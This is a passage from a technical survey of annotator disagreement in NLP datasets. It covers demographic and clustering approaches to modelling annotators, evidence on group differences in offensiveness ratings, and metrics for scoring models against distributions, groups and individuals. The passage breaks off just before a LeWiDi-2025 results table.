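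Five labels per item from a pool that is 30% minority include 1.5 minority labels on average, as do 15 labels per item from a pool that is 10% minority. The number of minority labels therefore seems to matter more than the total. A team that assigned two minority annotators to every item would need far fewer labels than one that recruited at random.

The simulated annotators followed the rules that NUTMEG assumes, which real annotators may not. Ivey and colleagues therefore tested it on POPQUORN, a dataset in which people of known age, gender, race and education rated emails for politeness and Reddit comments for offensiveness. They trained a language model with one output per subgroup on NUTMEG's labels, and compared its predictions with how often people outside the training data chose each label. On politeness, its predictions were closer to these frequencies than those of models trained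 on majority labels, MACE's labels or each annotator's own labels. On offensiveness, there was no significant difference.

They concluded that the offensiveness labels did not vary systematically between the subgroups. When they read the comments, they found disagreements that can easily arise between people of the same age or gender, such as whether a swear word makes an encouraging remark offensive.

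### Grouping annotators who agree

If annotators' judgements don't divide along demographic lines, a team can look for groups in the labels themselves. *Beyond Majority Voting* takes each pair of annotators and calculates how far they agree beyond chance on the items both have labelled. Subtracting this score from 1 gives a distance, and a standard clustering algorithm puts annotators who are close together in the same cluster. The number of clusters is usually the smallest number of annotators who labelled any one item. For eleven people who labelled the sentiment of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, the method found two clusters of three and one of five. Each cluster's majority label then becomes a training target.

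The experiments covered 40 datasets in 18 languages. In 25 of the datasets, the same few people had labelled every item, so each annotator formed their own cluster and the method changed nothing. On 11 of the other 15, training one model per cluster gave better results than training on majority labels. It also gave better results than training one model per annotator on 11 of the 15.

Some of these gains came from comparison with weak baselines. On Nigerian Pidgin, the models trained on clusters scored 51.4 and the model trained on majority labels scored 23.5. A program that always answered "negative" would score about 24, because 55% of the posts were negative. The majority-label models for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech also scored about the same as a program that always gave one answer.

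The experiments also don't show whether the clusters' outputs match the judgements of the people in them. The experiments combined the clusters' predictions in a vote and scored the result against the majority label of all the annotators. A high score means that clustering helps to predict the majority, but a cluster's output could still be a poor guide to what its own members would say.

*Voices in a Crowd* (2024) clusters annotators by their labelling patterns, then checks which demographic traits the members of each cluster share. A cluster might consist of highly educated, right-leaning annotators in a dataset where most people are neither. Sorting annotators by a single recorded trait would miss such a group and would often put people who disagree in the same group.

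Two annotators can be compared directly only if they have labelled some of the same items, and in a large crowd many pairs have not. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) avoids this problem by grouping people by values inferred from their answers. On a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, two clusters preserved 60% of the useful information about annotators and predicted labels better than the best demographic grouping. Eight clusters did about as well as a separate profile for each person. At least on that dataset, people differed in a few common ways that their demographics captured poorly.

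### Asking the group a comment targets

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that the people a comment targets are usually well placed to judge whether it is harmful, because they are the ones it would harm and they probably know the most about such harm. But they are often a small share of the annotators, so a majority vote can hide their opinion.

Their system has two parts. The first is a language model that lists the groups a comment targets. The second predicts how offensive a particular annotator would find the comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its input is the comment, a description of the annotator, such as "a 55-64 year old white female who has a bachelor's degree", and a summary of that person's answers to a survey about online content. The system finds the annotators who belong to a targeted group and predicts each one's rating.

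Fleisig and colleagues trained the second part on data from Kumar and colleagues, who had about 17,000 Americans rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Most comments had five ratings, and each person rated about 20 comments.

| Information given to the model | Average error for individual ratings |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and an identification number | 0.92 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
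| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

For members of the targeted group, the full description reduced the average error for individual ratings from 0.89 to 0.73, and the error for the group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59. The system can also predict how much members of the group will disagree, which helps to avoid treating them as if they all held the same view.

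Finding the right group was harder. Fleisig and colleagues checked 100 comments by hand and found that the system identified exactly the right groups for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%. For about one comment in five, it would predict the judgements of the wrong people. The approach also gives no clear answer when a comment sets two groups against each other, for instance by accusing one of hurting the other.

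Asking about attitudes may make some demographic questions unnecessary. A model given only a person's race, their social media use and whether they considered toxic posts a problem had an error of 0.79, the same as with full demographics. These questions are less intrusive than ones about sexual orientation or gender identity.

However, these results don't show that the model learned how groups judge. When demographics and survey answers were combined, over 91% of the descriptions each fit only one annotator. Fleisig and colleagues split the data by comment, so the same person's ratings could appear in both the training and test data. The model may therefore have used the descriptions to identify individual annotators and predict their ratings from how they had rated other comments. Identification numbers should have identified annotators even better, but they made the predictions worse.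 Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model made poor use of arbitrary numbers.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy, which Robinson described in 1950, is inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that white annotators may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but this doesn't mean that any particular white annotator would.

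A real difference between groups can be useless for predicting individuals. Suppose 45% of one group and 35% of another, equally large group would call a comment offensive. The best guess for any member of either group is "not offensive", which is right 60% of the time across the two groups. Group membership explains only about 1% of the variation in individual labels. But the difference of ten percentage points still matters to a forum that wants to know how each group would react.

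Group averages can help predict an individual's judgements. If 90% of one group and 20% of another would object, group membership is strong evidence of whether a person who has not labelled anything would object. How useful this is in practice depends on how much demographic groups actually differ.

### Testing whether demographics help

Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from Kumar and colleagues' data. They added a layer for each demographic group to the multi-task design, between the shared encoder and the annotators' output layers, so that the predictions for all women, for example, passed through the same extra layer. They did this separately for gender, age, education and sexual orientation.

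Extra layers give a model more parameters, which might improve its predictions even if the groups are irrelevant to the judgements. Orlikowski and colleagues therefore also trained models with annotators randomly shuffled between groups. For men, the F1 score was 68.0 without group layers, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with shuffled ones. For women, all three scores were between 62.2 and 62.4. No difference was statistically significant for any attribute.

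This shows that a single attribute adds little when the model already has a person's own labels, but not whether demographics help with strangers or whether combinations of attributes do better. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues found that age, gender, race and education barely improved predictions for strangers, even in combination. For people in the training data, the combination did improve predictions, but giving the model each person's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification numbers made no substantial difference.

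To find out why demographics had helped with known annotators, they compared people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data with people who had one of the most common combinations. Predictions improved most for people with unique combinations and did not improve consistently for people with common ones. The model had apparently used rare combinations to identify individuals, as may also have happened in Fleisig and colleagues' experiment.

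### Evidence that groups do differ

Many studies nevertheless find that demographic groups label differently. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) describes work by Sap and colleagues in which conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than others did, but rated African-American English as more toxic. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) cite a finding by Goyal and colleagues that LGBTQ annotators consider homophobic content more toxic. Both findings involve content tied to a particular group, whereas Kumar and colleagues' comments are a broad mixture, in which such differences are easier to miss.

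*P1SCO* (2026) studied a different kind of task, in which annotators labelled the social dimensions of exchanges on Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. Across more than 28,000 labels, gender, age, political ideology, nationality and personality all predicted which labels annotators chose, and annotators in the same demographic group agreed more with each other than annotators did overall.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured how well each annotator's labels agreed with the aggregated ones, and found no significant difference between men and women or among conservatives, moderates and liberals. However, Fleisig and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that aggregated labels match white annotators' opinions better than those of Black annotators.

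Some of these conflicts may come from differences in statistical method. Maurer and colleagues analysed four datasets of harmful language with a method that accounts for some people giving higher ratings in general. Without this adjustment, a few strict raters in a small group can make the whole group seem stricter. No demographic trait had a clear effect by itself on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings or on the ratings in a hate speech dataset. An earlier analysis of POPQUORN had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that their adjustment for individual strictness may explain the difference.

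They did find that combinations of traits affected ratings. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. An analysis of age alone could miss both patterns, because they partly cancel out. On POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. But when Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of a third dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. So a combination that seems important in one panel may not matter in another.

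*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) makes the strongest case for combining attributes. Its model turns everything recorded about a person, such as education, politics, age, race and gender, into a learned list of numbers. Training makes two people's lists more similar if they gave the same label to the same text, and less similar if they didn't. To predict a person's label for a text, the model combines their list with a representation of the text.

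On hate speech, this model reached an F1 of 72.5, compared with 60.8 for the multi-task design and 41.5 for a model trained on majority labels. On Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, it reached 64.5, compared with 54.3 and 48.6 respectively. Zhang and Çöltekin attribute the 2023 result to the separate output layers, which had only about 20 training labels each. This is plausible, since the multi-task design also performed poorly on sparse data in earlier experiments.

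But most of their test annotators were also in the training data. This was true of at least 2,262 of the 2,263 annotators for hate speech and about two-thirds of those for toxicity. Each person had so many attributes that the model could again have recognised individuals, and the experiment included no version with identification numbers for comparison. The gains also depended on how the model represented the text. When Zhang and Çöltekin replaced their preferred text encoder with RoBERTa, the majority-label model's score on hate speech rose to 70.2, while the demographic model scored 71.0. On toxicity, the gain shrank to about three points. *Beyond Demographics* still gives better evidence about predicting the judgements of new people, because it tested combinations of attributes on people the model had never seen.

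### Small effects that show up in averages

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the evidence is mixed partly because studies score predictions about individuals. In its three datasets, no demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about an item. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

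A 6.2% share of the variation can still reflect a large difference between groups. If two equally large groups together call a comment offensive 40% of the time, that share corresponds to a gap of about 24 points, with one group at 52% and the other at 28%. Most of the variation is within the groups, which makes predictions about individuals unreliable, but it largely averages out when a team predicts what proportion of a group would object.

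Wang and colleagues then asked language models to predict people's judgements with and without a demographic profile. For individuals, the profile made almost no difference, and balanced accuracy went from 58.7% to at most 58.9%. For groups, the correlation between predicted and actual judgements rose from 0.27 to 0.30, and for the whole population it rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.54.

Profiles may improve the prediction for the population simply by making the model's answers vary. A model that sees only the comment has nothing to distinguish one annotator from another, so the average of its yes-or-no answers tends to be close to 0 or 1. Different profiles move that average towards the middle. On a divisive comment, that would be an improvement even if the model had learned nothing accurate about the groups. Giving the model shuffled profiles, like the shuffled groups in the 2023 experiment,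 would help to separate this effect from that of real knowledge about the groups.

A more direct test measured whether the models could tell which comments a group would judge unusually harshly or leniently, beyond its general tendency. Only models that Wang and colleagues prompted to reason about the person's background did better than chance, and by less than four percentage points.

### When a profile produces a stereotype

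When a language model has learned little about how a group judges, its predictions may reflect common assumptions about that group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested for this in 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model rated texts on a five-point scale, once with no profile and once with an instruction to answer as a member of a particular group. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the five ratings with the ratings given by real people in that group.

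Without a profile, most models were closest to white annotators, and all were closest to college-educated ones. The table shows how profiles changed the average ratings of instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests. If a model represented a group accurately, the two columns would match. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Group and task | Group's actual difference from the average annotator | Change caused by the profile |
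|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White annotators, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators. They also predicted a difference for women, who actually rated offensiveness almost exactly as the average annotator did. For Asian annotators' politeness ratings, the predictions shifted in the wrong direction.

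Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator made its offensiveness ratings match Black annotators' ratings less well than giving it no profile. The same happened with women and Asian annotators, while profiles for white people and men improved the match on average across the three tasks. The effect averaged over all groups was close to zero, so checking only the average would have missed the harm. Wang and colleagues also averaged their group results, which could hide similar losses.

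Versions of the same models without instruction tuning did better, and adding profiles brought their ratings closer to those of every group. But without profiles these models overestimated offensiveness, and almost any profile lowered their ratings. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from correcting that overestimate rather than from capturing the views of particular groups.

Occhipinti and colleagues warn against using demographic prompts instead of recruiting annotators from the groups concerned. Fleisig and colleagues give the same warning about their own system, and suggest using its predictions to find comments that members of a particular community should label. A wrong prediction would then lead a team to collect unnecessary labels, but the group's recorded judgement would still come from its members.

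## How to score a model when there is no single right label

A model can predict a distribution, a group's judgement or one person's label, and a test has to compare it with the same kind of target. Accuracy against the majority label doesn't do this. Consider four sets of predictions for the comment that four of ten annotators called offensive:

- "not offensive" for everyone
- "not offensive" for all of group A and "offensive" for all of group B
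- the correct label for each of the ten people
- "offensive" for four people, but the wrong four

A majority vote over any of these sets gives "not offensive", which is the majority label, so all four have an accuracy of 100%. Accuracy can't show whether a model represents the dissenters perfectly or ignores them.

### Comparing two distributions

The simplest measure for distributions is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares:

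MD = Σ |p_c − q_c| (summed over the labels c)

Here p_c is the share of annotators who chose label c, and q_c is the share the model predicts. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 2 when they don't overlap. A model that predicts "not offensive" for everyone is off by 0.4 on both shares, so its distance is 0.8.

Manhattan distance ignores the order of the labels. In the earlier sarcasm example, the two models that put 90% of their probability one point and four points away from the annotators' answer both have a Manhattan distance of 1.8. The Wasserstein distance also measures how far the probability would have to move:

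W = Σ |P_k − Q_k| (summed over the points k of the scale)

P_k and Q_k are the actual and predicted shares at point k or below. This is the same comparison of cumulative shares as in the ordinal loss, so the two models again score 0.9 and 3.6. The largest possible distance depends on the length of the scale, so scores on six-point and eleven-point scales are not directly comparable.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is based on the KL divergence, but compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

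JSD = ½ Σ p_c log (p_c / m_c) + ½ Σ q_c log (q_c / m_c)

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Predicting "not offensive" for everyone scores 0.24. Predicting by group puts "offensive" at 30% and scores 0.01.

Researchers can also use cross-entropy, the training loss for soft labels, as a test score.

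### Objections to cross-entropy

Rizzi and colleagues argued in 2024 that cross-entropy is a poor way to score predicted distributions. Xu and Jurgens summarise the objections: it isn't symmetric, can penalise mistakes unfairly, and may hide meaningful differences between models. Rizzi and colleagues preferred Manhattan or Euclidean distance for yes-or-no labels, but found that the measures they examined had limits with more than two labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition on learning from disagreement replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan and Wasserstein distances for this reason.

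For the ten-annotator comment, estimates of 1% and 79% for "offensive" are both 39 points from the true 40%, but their cross-entropies are 1.85 and 1.03. Swapping the annotators' shares with the 1% estimate changes the score from 1.85 to 0.51, so cross-entropy isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

Even a perfect prediction for this comment scores 0.67, not zero. On a comment that everyone agrees on, a model gets the same score by giving the correct label a probability of only 51%. Two equally good models can therefore have different average scores on two datasets because one set of annotators was more divided.

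An estimate of 0% makes the score infinite, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Programs usually avoid this by replacing 0 with a tiny number, but the score then depends on which number they use. With one in a million, predicting "not offensive" for everyone scores 5.5, and with one in a trillion it scores 11.1.

Cross-entropy still has an advantage when few people labelled each item. Suppose 10% of a population would call each of many comments offensive, and five random people label each comment. About 59% of the comments will receive no "offensive" labels. A model that correctly predicts 10% has an average Manhattan distance of 0.24 from the recorded shares, while a model that always predicts 0% has a distance of 0.20. The model that ignores the minority therefore scores better on Manhattan distance. Average cross-entropy is lowest for the correct prediction of 10%, however few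 annotators there are. Teams with small panels would benefit from reporting both measures.

### Errors about individuals and groups

For individual judgements, the usual measure is the error rate, the share of annotators whose label the model got wrong. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the error rate for an item with a annotators is:

ER = (1/a) Σ |t_k − p_k| (summed over the annotators k)

Here t_k is the label annotator k gave and p_k is the model's prediction for that person. On an ordered scale, the normalised absolute distance counts near misses as smaller errors:

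NAD = (1/a) Σ |t_k − p_k| / s

The number s is the range of the scale, which is 5 for a scale from 1 to 6. Predicting 3 for someone who answered 2 adds 0.2 to the sum, and predicting 6 adds 0.8.

Leonardelli and colleagues calculate these scores for each item and then average over items. In their irony data, between 2 and 21 people labelled each item, so a label on an item with two annotators counts about ten times as much as one on an item with 21. Averaging over annotators, as in the AART experiments, would give each person equal weight.

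An evaluator can also calculate the same error rates separately for each group. The worst-group score is the score for the group whose judgements the model predicts least well. The table applies these measures to the four sets of predictions.

| Prediction | Accuracy on majority label | Manhattan distance | Individual error | Error in group A | Error in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not offensive" for everyone | 100% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 1 |
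| "Not offensive" for A, "offensive" for B | 100% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Correct label for each person | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Offensive" for the wrong four people | 100% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 1 |

The predictions in the last row have a perfect Manhattan distance because they include the right number of objections. But they miss all four people who objected and wrongly mark four others as objecting, so they are wrong about eight people out of ten. This would not matter for measuring how divided a forum's members are, but a personal filter based on these predictions would be worse than having no filter.

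The individual error of 0.4 in the first row is an average of 0 for six people and 1 for the other four, so it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The error for group B shows that the model is wrong about everyone in that group.

Worst-group scores are unreliable when groups are small, because the worst of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate the model's error on that group. Suppose ten groups each contribute 20 test labels, and the model's true error rate is 20% for every group. There is about a 60% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 35% or more. Checking the worst-scoring group on a second set of labels would show whether the problem is real.

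*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing framework that reports scores over all labels, by person, by text and by demographic trait. Each trait score is an average over the groups in a category, such as all the age groups, so a team also needs each group's score to find a badly served group. Xu and Jurgens point out that such reports describe gaps between groups without establishing which gaps are unfair.

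Scoring a model by demographic group can also overlook people whose judgements are unusual. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and gave each annotator a disagreement score. This was the share of a text's other annotators who chose a different label, averaged over all the texts the person labelled. The study found larger errors for people with higher disagreement scores, but not for people who had given fewer labels.

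Part of this result arises because some of the 15 algorithms were simple averages, which are bound to be less accurate for people whose judgements are further from everyone else's. But the analysis covered several kinds of model, including ones designed to learn individual tendencies, so a good average score is weak evidence that a model predicts dissenters well. A team can check by reporting errors separately for people with high and low disagreement scores.

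### Scoring against people's stable opinions

Many products have to make one decision for everybody. A model may correctly predict that 40% of people would call a comment offensive, but if the forum leaves it up, 40% will still disagree. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to measure what proportion of people would agree with a classifier's decisions.

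Comparing decisions with every recorded label would exaggerate the disagreement, because annotators don't always repeat their own answers. Gordon and colleagues therefore try to estimate each annotator's usual answer to an item, which they call the primary label. For a yes-or-no task, the method has four steps:

1. Find how often people change their answer when they label the same item twice. If this rate is r, the chance that a single label differs from the person's primary label is f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. Gordon and colleagues calculate f separately for items with different levels of agreement, because people waver more on contested ones.
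2. Correct the recorded share p of each label for these slips: p* = (p − f)/(1 − 2f). If the result is negative, set it to zero.
3. Draw about ten labels per item at random from the corrected shares.
4. Compare the classifier's single decision with each of those labels, using any standard measure.

In the data on toxic comments, people changed their answers 29.1% of the time on items that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, which makes f about 0.176. If 60% of annotators called a comment toxic, the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352), or about 65%. The majority grows because the correction removes the effect of random slips.

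Gordon and colleagues applied the method to an ideal classifier that always predicts the majority label. Such a classifier scores perfectly on a conventional test. For toxic comments, they measured performance by ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. The other scores are accuracies.

| Task | Conventional test | Every recorded label | Estimated primary labels |
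|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | 1 | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | 100% | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 100% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in CIFAR-10H photographs | 100% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Word meanings | 100% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The summary of *The Disagreement Deconvolution* describes a correction from 0.95 to 0.73 for toxic comments, but 0.95 is a published model's score and 0.73 is the ideal classifier's. Gordon and colleagues tested one real toxicity model, and the correction lowered its score from 0.973 to 0.726 and its recall, the share of toxic labels it found, from 0.827 to 0.499.

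These results are from 2021, and the real model used an older type of neural network. A better model would still face the limit on accuracy, because no single answer can agree with more people than the majority label does. The ideal classifier's scores are not the highest possible on every measure, although Gordon and colleagues describe them that way. The real model's recall of 0.499 was slightly higher than the ideal classifier's 0.494, and a model that labelled every comment toxic would have a recall of 1.

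The correction depends on how well f is known. Two of the datasets contained enough repeated labels to measure it. For the others, Gordon and colleagues estimated it from how well a recommender-style model could reproduce each annotator's labels. On the adult content data, where they could use both methods, f averaged 0.054 from repeated labels and 0.226 from the recommender. The credibility score of 62.6% relies on the recommender method, so it may be too high.

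A further check of the method used 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same toxic comment at least three times, with that person's most common answer taken as their true primary label. The correction removed about 27% of the error in measured accuracy and 36% of the error in ROC AUC.

The method also counts an answer as wrong if it isn't the person's primary label, although someone who wavers between two answers might accept either. Because every person counts equally, a developer can raise the score most easily by predicting the largest group better. A team that wants to protect a minority still needs separate scores for that group.

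### New texts and new people

Any of these measures can give a misleadingly good result if the test doesn't match the intended use. Each test example pairs a text with a person, and either can be new to the model:

| Text | Person | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| In training data | In training data | Filling in labels that known people didn't give |
| New | In training data | Predicting existing users' reactions to new texts |
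| In training data | New | Predicting a new user's reaction to texts that others have labelled |
| New | New | Predicting a new user's reaction to new texts |

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues tested models on new texts, but with annotators who were already in the training data, so the results can't show how well a model predicts the labels of a new annotator. A separate test on new annotators does measure this, but the same texts could appear in both training and testing.

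Sharing texts between the training and test data can make the task easier. If two members of group B called a comment offensive in the training data, a model might predict the third member's label by memorising that people objected to that comment. It could then do much worse on a new comment. Lo and colleagues avoid this by default by keeping both the test users and the test texts out of the training data. They also offer a version that allows shared texts, which researchers can use to measure how much a model gains from training on other people's labels for the same texts.

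PERSEVAL allows two ways of adapting a model to new users. Developers can include a few of the test users' labels in the training data, or train the model first and give it those labels afterwards. The second option is closer to how a product works when it asks new users to judge a few examples at sign-up. If a framework identifies users only by number, developers must use one of these options. If it also records users' traits, a team can test the model without any of their labels and then measure how much a few help.

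All the annotators in the LeWiDi-2025 test sets also appeared in the training data, which Leonardelli and colleagues list as a limitation. The error rates for predicting individual annotators' labels therefore apply to annotators seen in training.

### Whether the pattern of agreement survives

Even a low individual error rate can hide a distorted picture of who agrees with whom. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning*, propose a measure of this called the difference of inter-annotator consistency, or DIC. For every pair of annotators, it calculates Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. One table, M, holds the kappas for the annotators' real labels, and another, M′, holds the kappas for the labels the model predicts for them. The measure compares the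 two tables:

DIC = ‖M − M′‖ / ‖M‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A DIC of 0 means the predicted annotators agree with one another exactly as the real ones do.

In the earlier example of 100 comments, groups A and B agree on 60 and disagree on 40. A model that predicts the majority label for everybody gets 88% of the individual labels right, because it misses only group B's 120 dissenting labels out of 1,000. However, its predictions show the two groups agreeing perfectly, when their real kappa is 0.31, and its DIC is 0.57. Another model that is also right 88% of the time but makes its mistakes at random preserves some of the division between the groups, and its DIC is about 0.42.

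Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on videos labelled for emotion by 13 people and street photographs judged by 10 people on qualities such as safety. Random labels had a DIC of 0.86 to 0.93, and giving every annotator the majority label had a DIC of 0.51 to 0.61. QuMAB, the model that lets annotators' learned representations influence one another, had a DIC of 0.23 to 0.54.

Some differences between models would have been hard to see from accuracy alone. On the safety judgements, the models D-LEMA and MaDL were right 47% and 46% of the time, but MaDL had the better DIC, 0.29 against 0.36. On judgements of whether a street looked happy, D-LEMA had a DIC of 0.62, worse than the 0.54 for giving everyone the majority label. A model that makes separate predictions for each person can therefore represent the relationships between people's judgements less accurately than one that predicts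 the same label for everyone.

DIC compares only patterns of agreement, so it can't replace an error rate. A model that swapped "offensive" and "not offensive" in every label would have a perfect DIC of 0 even though all its predictions were wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend using DIC alongside accuracy. DIC also requires pairs of annotators who have labelled enough of the same items, which is realistic for a panel of ten but not for most large crowds.

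## The trade-off between group accuracy and individual fit

If a model predicts that 40% of annotators will call the ten-annotator comment offensive, it matches the panel's split exactly. But 40% describes any one annotator poorly, because each either found the comment offensive or didn't. Predicting a person's judgement requires information about that person, but many datasets contain only a few dozen labels from each annotator. Developers therefore have to decide how much a model should rely on one person's labels and how much on everyone's.

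### How much error each kind of information removes

Suppose "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, and a prediction's error is the squared difference between it and the person's label. The best prediction is then the average label of everyone about whom the model has the same information, and its average error is the variance of their labels.

| Information the model receives | Best prediction | Average squared error |
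|---|---|---|
| The comment | 0.4 for everyone | 0.24 |
| The comment and the annotator's group | 0.14 for group A, 1 for group B | 0.086 |
| The comment and the annotator's identity | Each person's own label | 0 |

The drop from 0.24 to 0.086 follows from the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | g)] + Var(E[Y | g])

Here Y is the label of a randomly chosen annotator, g is that annotator's group, and E is an average. E[Var(Y | g)] is the average variance within groups. Group A's labels have a variance of 1/7 × 6/7, or 0.122, and group B's have none, so the average over the ten annotators is 0.086. Var(E[Y | g]) is the variance between the two groups' averages, which is 0.154. Giving the model each annotator's group removes the variance between groups and leaves the 0.086 within them.

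Real groups rarely divide this neatly. In the datasets Wang and colleagues analysed, no demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about an item. At that rate, knowing the group would lower the error only from 0.24 to about 0.225.

An error of zero for individuals is also too optimistic, because it assumes that each of the ten people would repeat their answer if asked again. When annotators relabelled contentious comments two weeks later, their consistency suggested that they gave their usual answer about 85% of the time. This inconsistency has a variance of 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, which no model of the person can remove. If the total variance is 0.24, even knowing everyone's usual answer would remove less than half of that total.

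### Why finer targets are harder to learn

These limits apply to a model that has the right averages. A real model has to estimate those averages from labels, and the more finely it divides people, the fewer labels it has for each estimate. The irony data in the LeWiDi-2025 competition include 60,471 training labels from 506 annotators. A model of the whole population can use all of these labels, while a separate model of each person would have about 120 on average, and only 10 for some people.

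Pooling, the sharing of data between annotators, determines how a model deals with this. Suppose people object to a certain kind of comment 40% of the time on average, but their individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance between people, u, is then 0.2², or 0.04. The remaining variance, v, is 0.20, and comes from each person objecting to some of these comments and not to others. If a model has n labels from a person, its expected squared error on that person's next label is:

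- full pooling: v + u
- no pooling: v + v/n
- partial pooling: v + uv/(v + nu)

Full pooling predicts 40% for everyone, while no pooling predicts the rate at which each person has objected so far. Partial pooling predicts a weighted average of the two, in which the person's own rate has a weight of n/(n + v/u), or n/(n + 5) here.

| Labels from the person | Full pooling | No pooling | Partial pooling |
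|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.400 | 0.233 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| 20 | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| 100 | 0.240 | 0.202 | 0.202 |

With fewer than five labels from a person, a model of that person predicts their judgements less well than the population average does. The break-even point is v/u labels, so it is higher when people are more alike or less consistent. It is also higher for real models, which have to estimate how a person reacts to many kinds of text rather than a single rate.

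Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. With five labels, full pooling adds 0.04 of bias to the unavoidable error of 0.20, because the model ignores real differences between people. No pooling adds 0.04 of variance instead, because five labels are a small sample. Partial pooling adds 0.01 of bias and 0.01 of variance, which is half as much added error as either alternative.

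In this example, partial pooling amounts to giving each person five imaginary labels, two of them "offensive". Someone who labels their first three comments "offensive" gets a predicted rate of 5/8, or about 63%, rather than 100%. After a hundred real labels, the imaginary ones have little effect on the prediction.

A model can also pull its estimates towards the average of a subgroup. Suppose subgroups account for half of the variance between people, which is far more than demographic groups usually do. Using the subgroup average then lowers the error from 0.24 to 0.22 for someone who has not labelled anything, but only from 0.208 to 0.207 for someone with 20 labels. This is one reason demographic details add so little once a model has a person's own labels.

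Partial pooling has the lowest average error, but not the lowest error for everyone. If a person objects to 90% of these comments and has labelled five, the partially pooled estimate will average 65%. Partial pooling then adds about 0.067 to the error on this person's next label, compared with 0.018 for no pooling. For a person whose true rate is 40%, partial pooling adds 0.012 and no pooling adds 0.048. Partial pooling therefore helps people with typical opinions but can make predictions worse for people with unusual ones, at least until they have labelled more comments.

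### From guesses about people to shares of a population

Accurate predictions for each person can still produce a poor prediction for the population. Suppose each of ten people has a 40% chance of answering "yes" to a question. The most accurate guess for each person is "no", which is right 60% of the time. But counting the ten guesses gives a "yes" share of 0%, when the expected share is 40%.

The mistake comes from rounding each probability to a yes or no before adding them up. If the model averages the ten probabilities instead, it gets 40% again. It could also get the right share by guessing "yes" at random for each person 40% of the time, but those guesses would be wrong 48% of the time instead of 40%. A model that has to give one answer per person therefore can't match the group's share and also make as few individual errors as possible.

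Averaging helps only if the errors in the probabilities cancel out. Suppose a model's probability for each person is off by 20 percentage points, and the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. Its predicted share for a group of a hundred people will typically be off by only about 2 points. A second model that overestimates everyone's probability by 5 points is much more accurate about each individual, but its predicted share is off by 5 points for a group of any size.

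### LeWiDi-2025: the same systems on both targets

The LeWiDi-2025 competition scored systems on population distributions and on individual judgements, using the same test items. Leonardelli and colleagues chose four datasets in which annotators judged:

- whether replies on social media were ironic (18,778 exchanges in nine languages, 506 annotators)
- how sarcastic a response was, from 1 to 6 (7,036 responses, 872 annotators)
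- how closely two questions paraphrased each other, from −5 to 5 (500 pairs, four annotators)
- whether one sentence followed from another (500 items from the VariErr data, four annotators)

Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The organisers ranked the systems separately on each dataset and target, treating them as tied if a statistical test found no significant difference. They averaged each system's ranks over the four datasets. A team that skipped a dataset got the random-guessing score for it, so the overall ranking favoured systems that did well on all four. The table shows the five best systems and a baseline that always gave the most frequent label or distribution from the training data.

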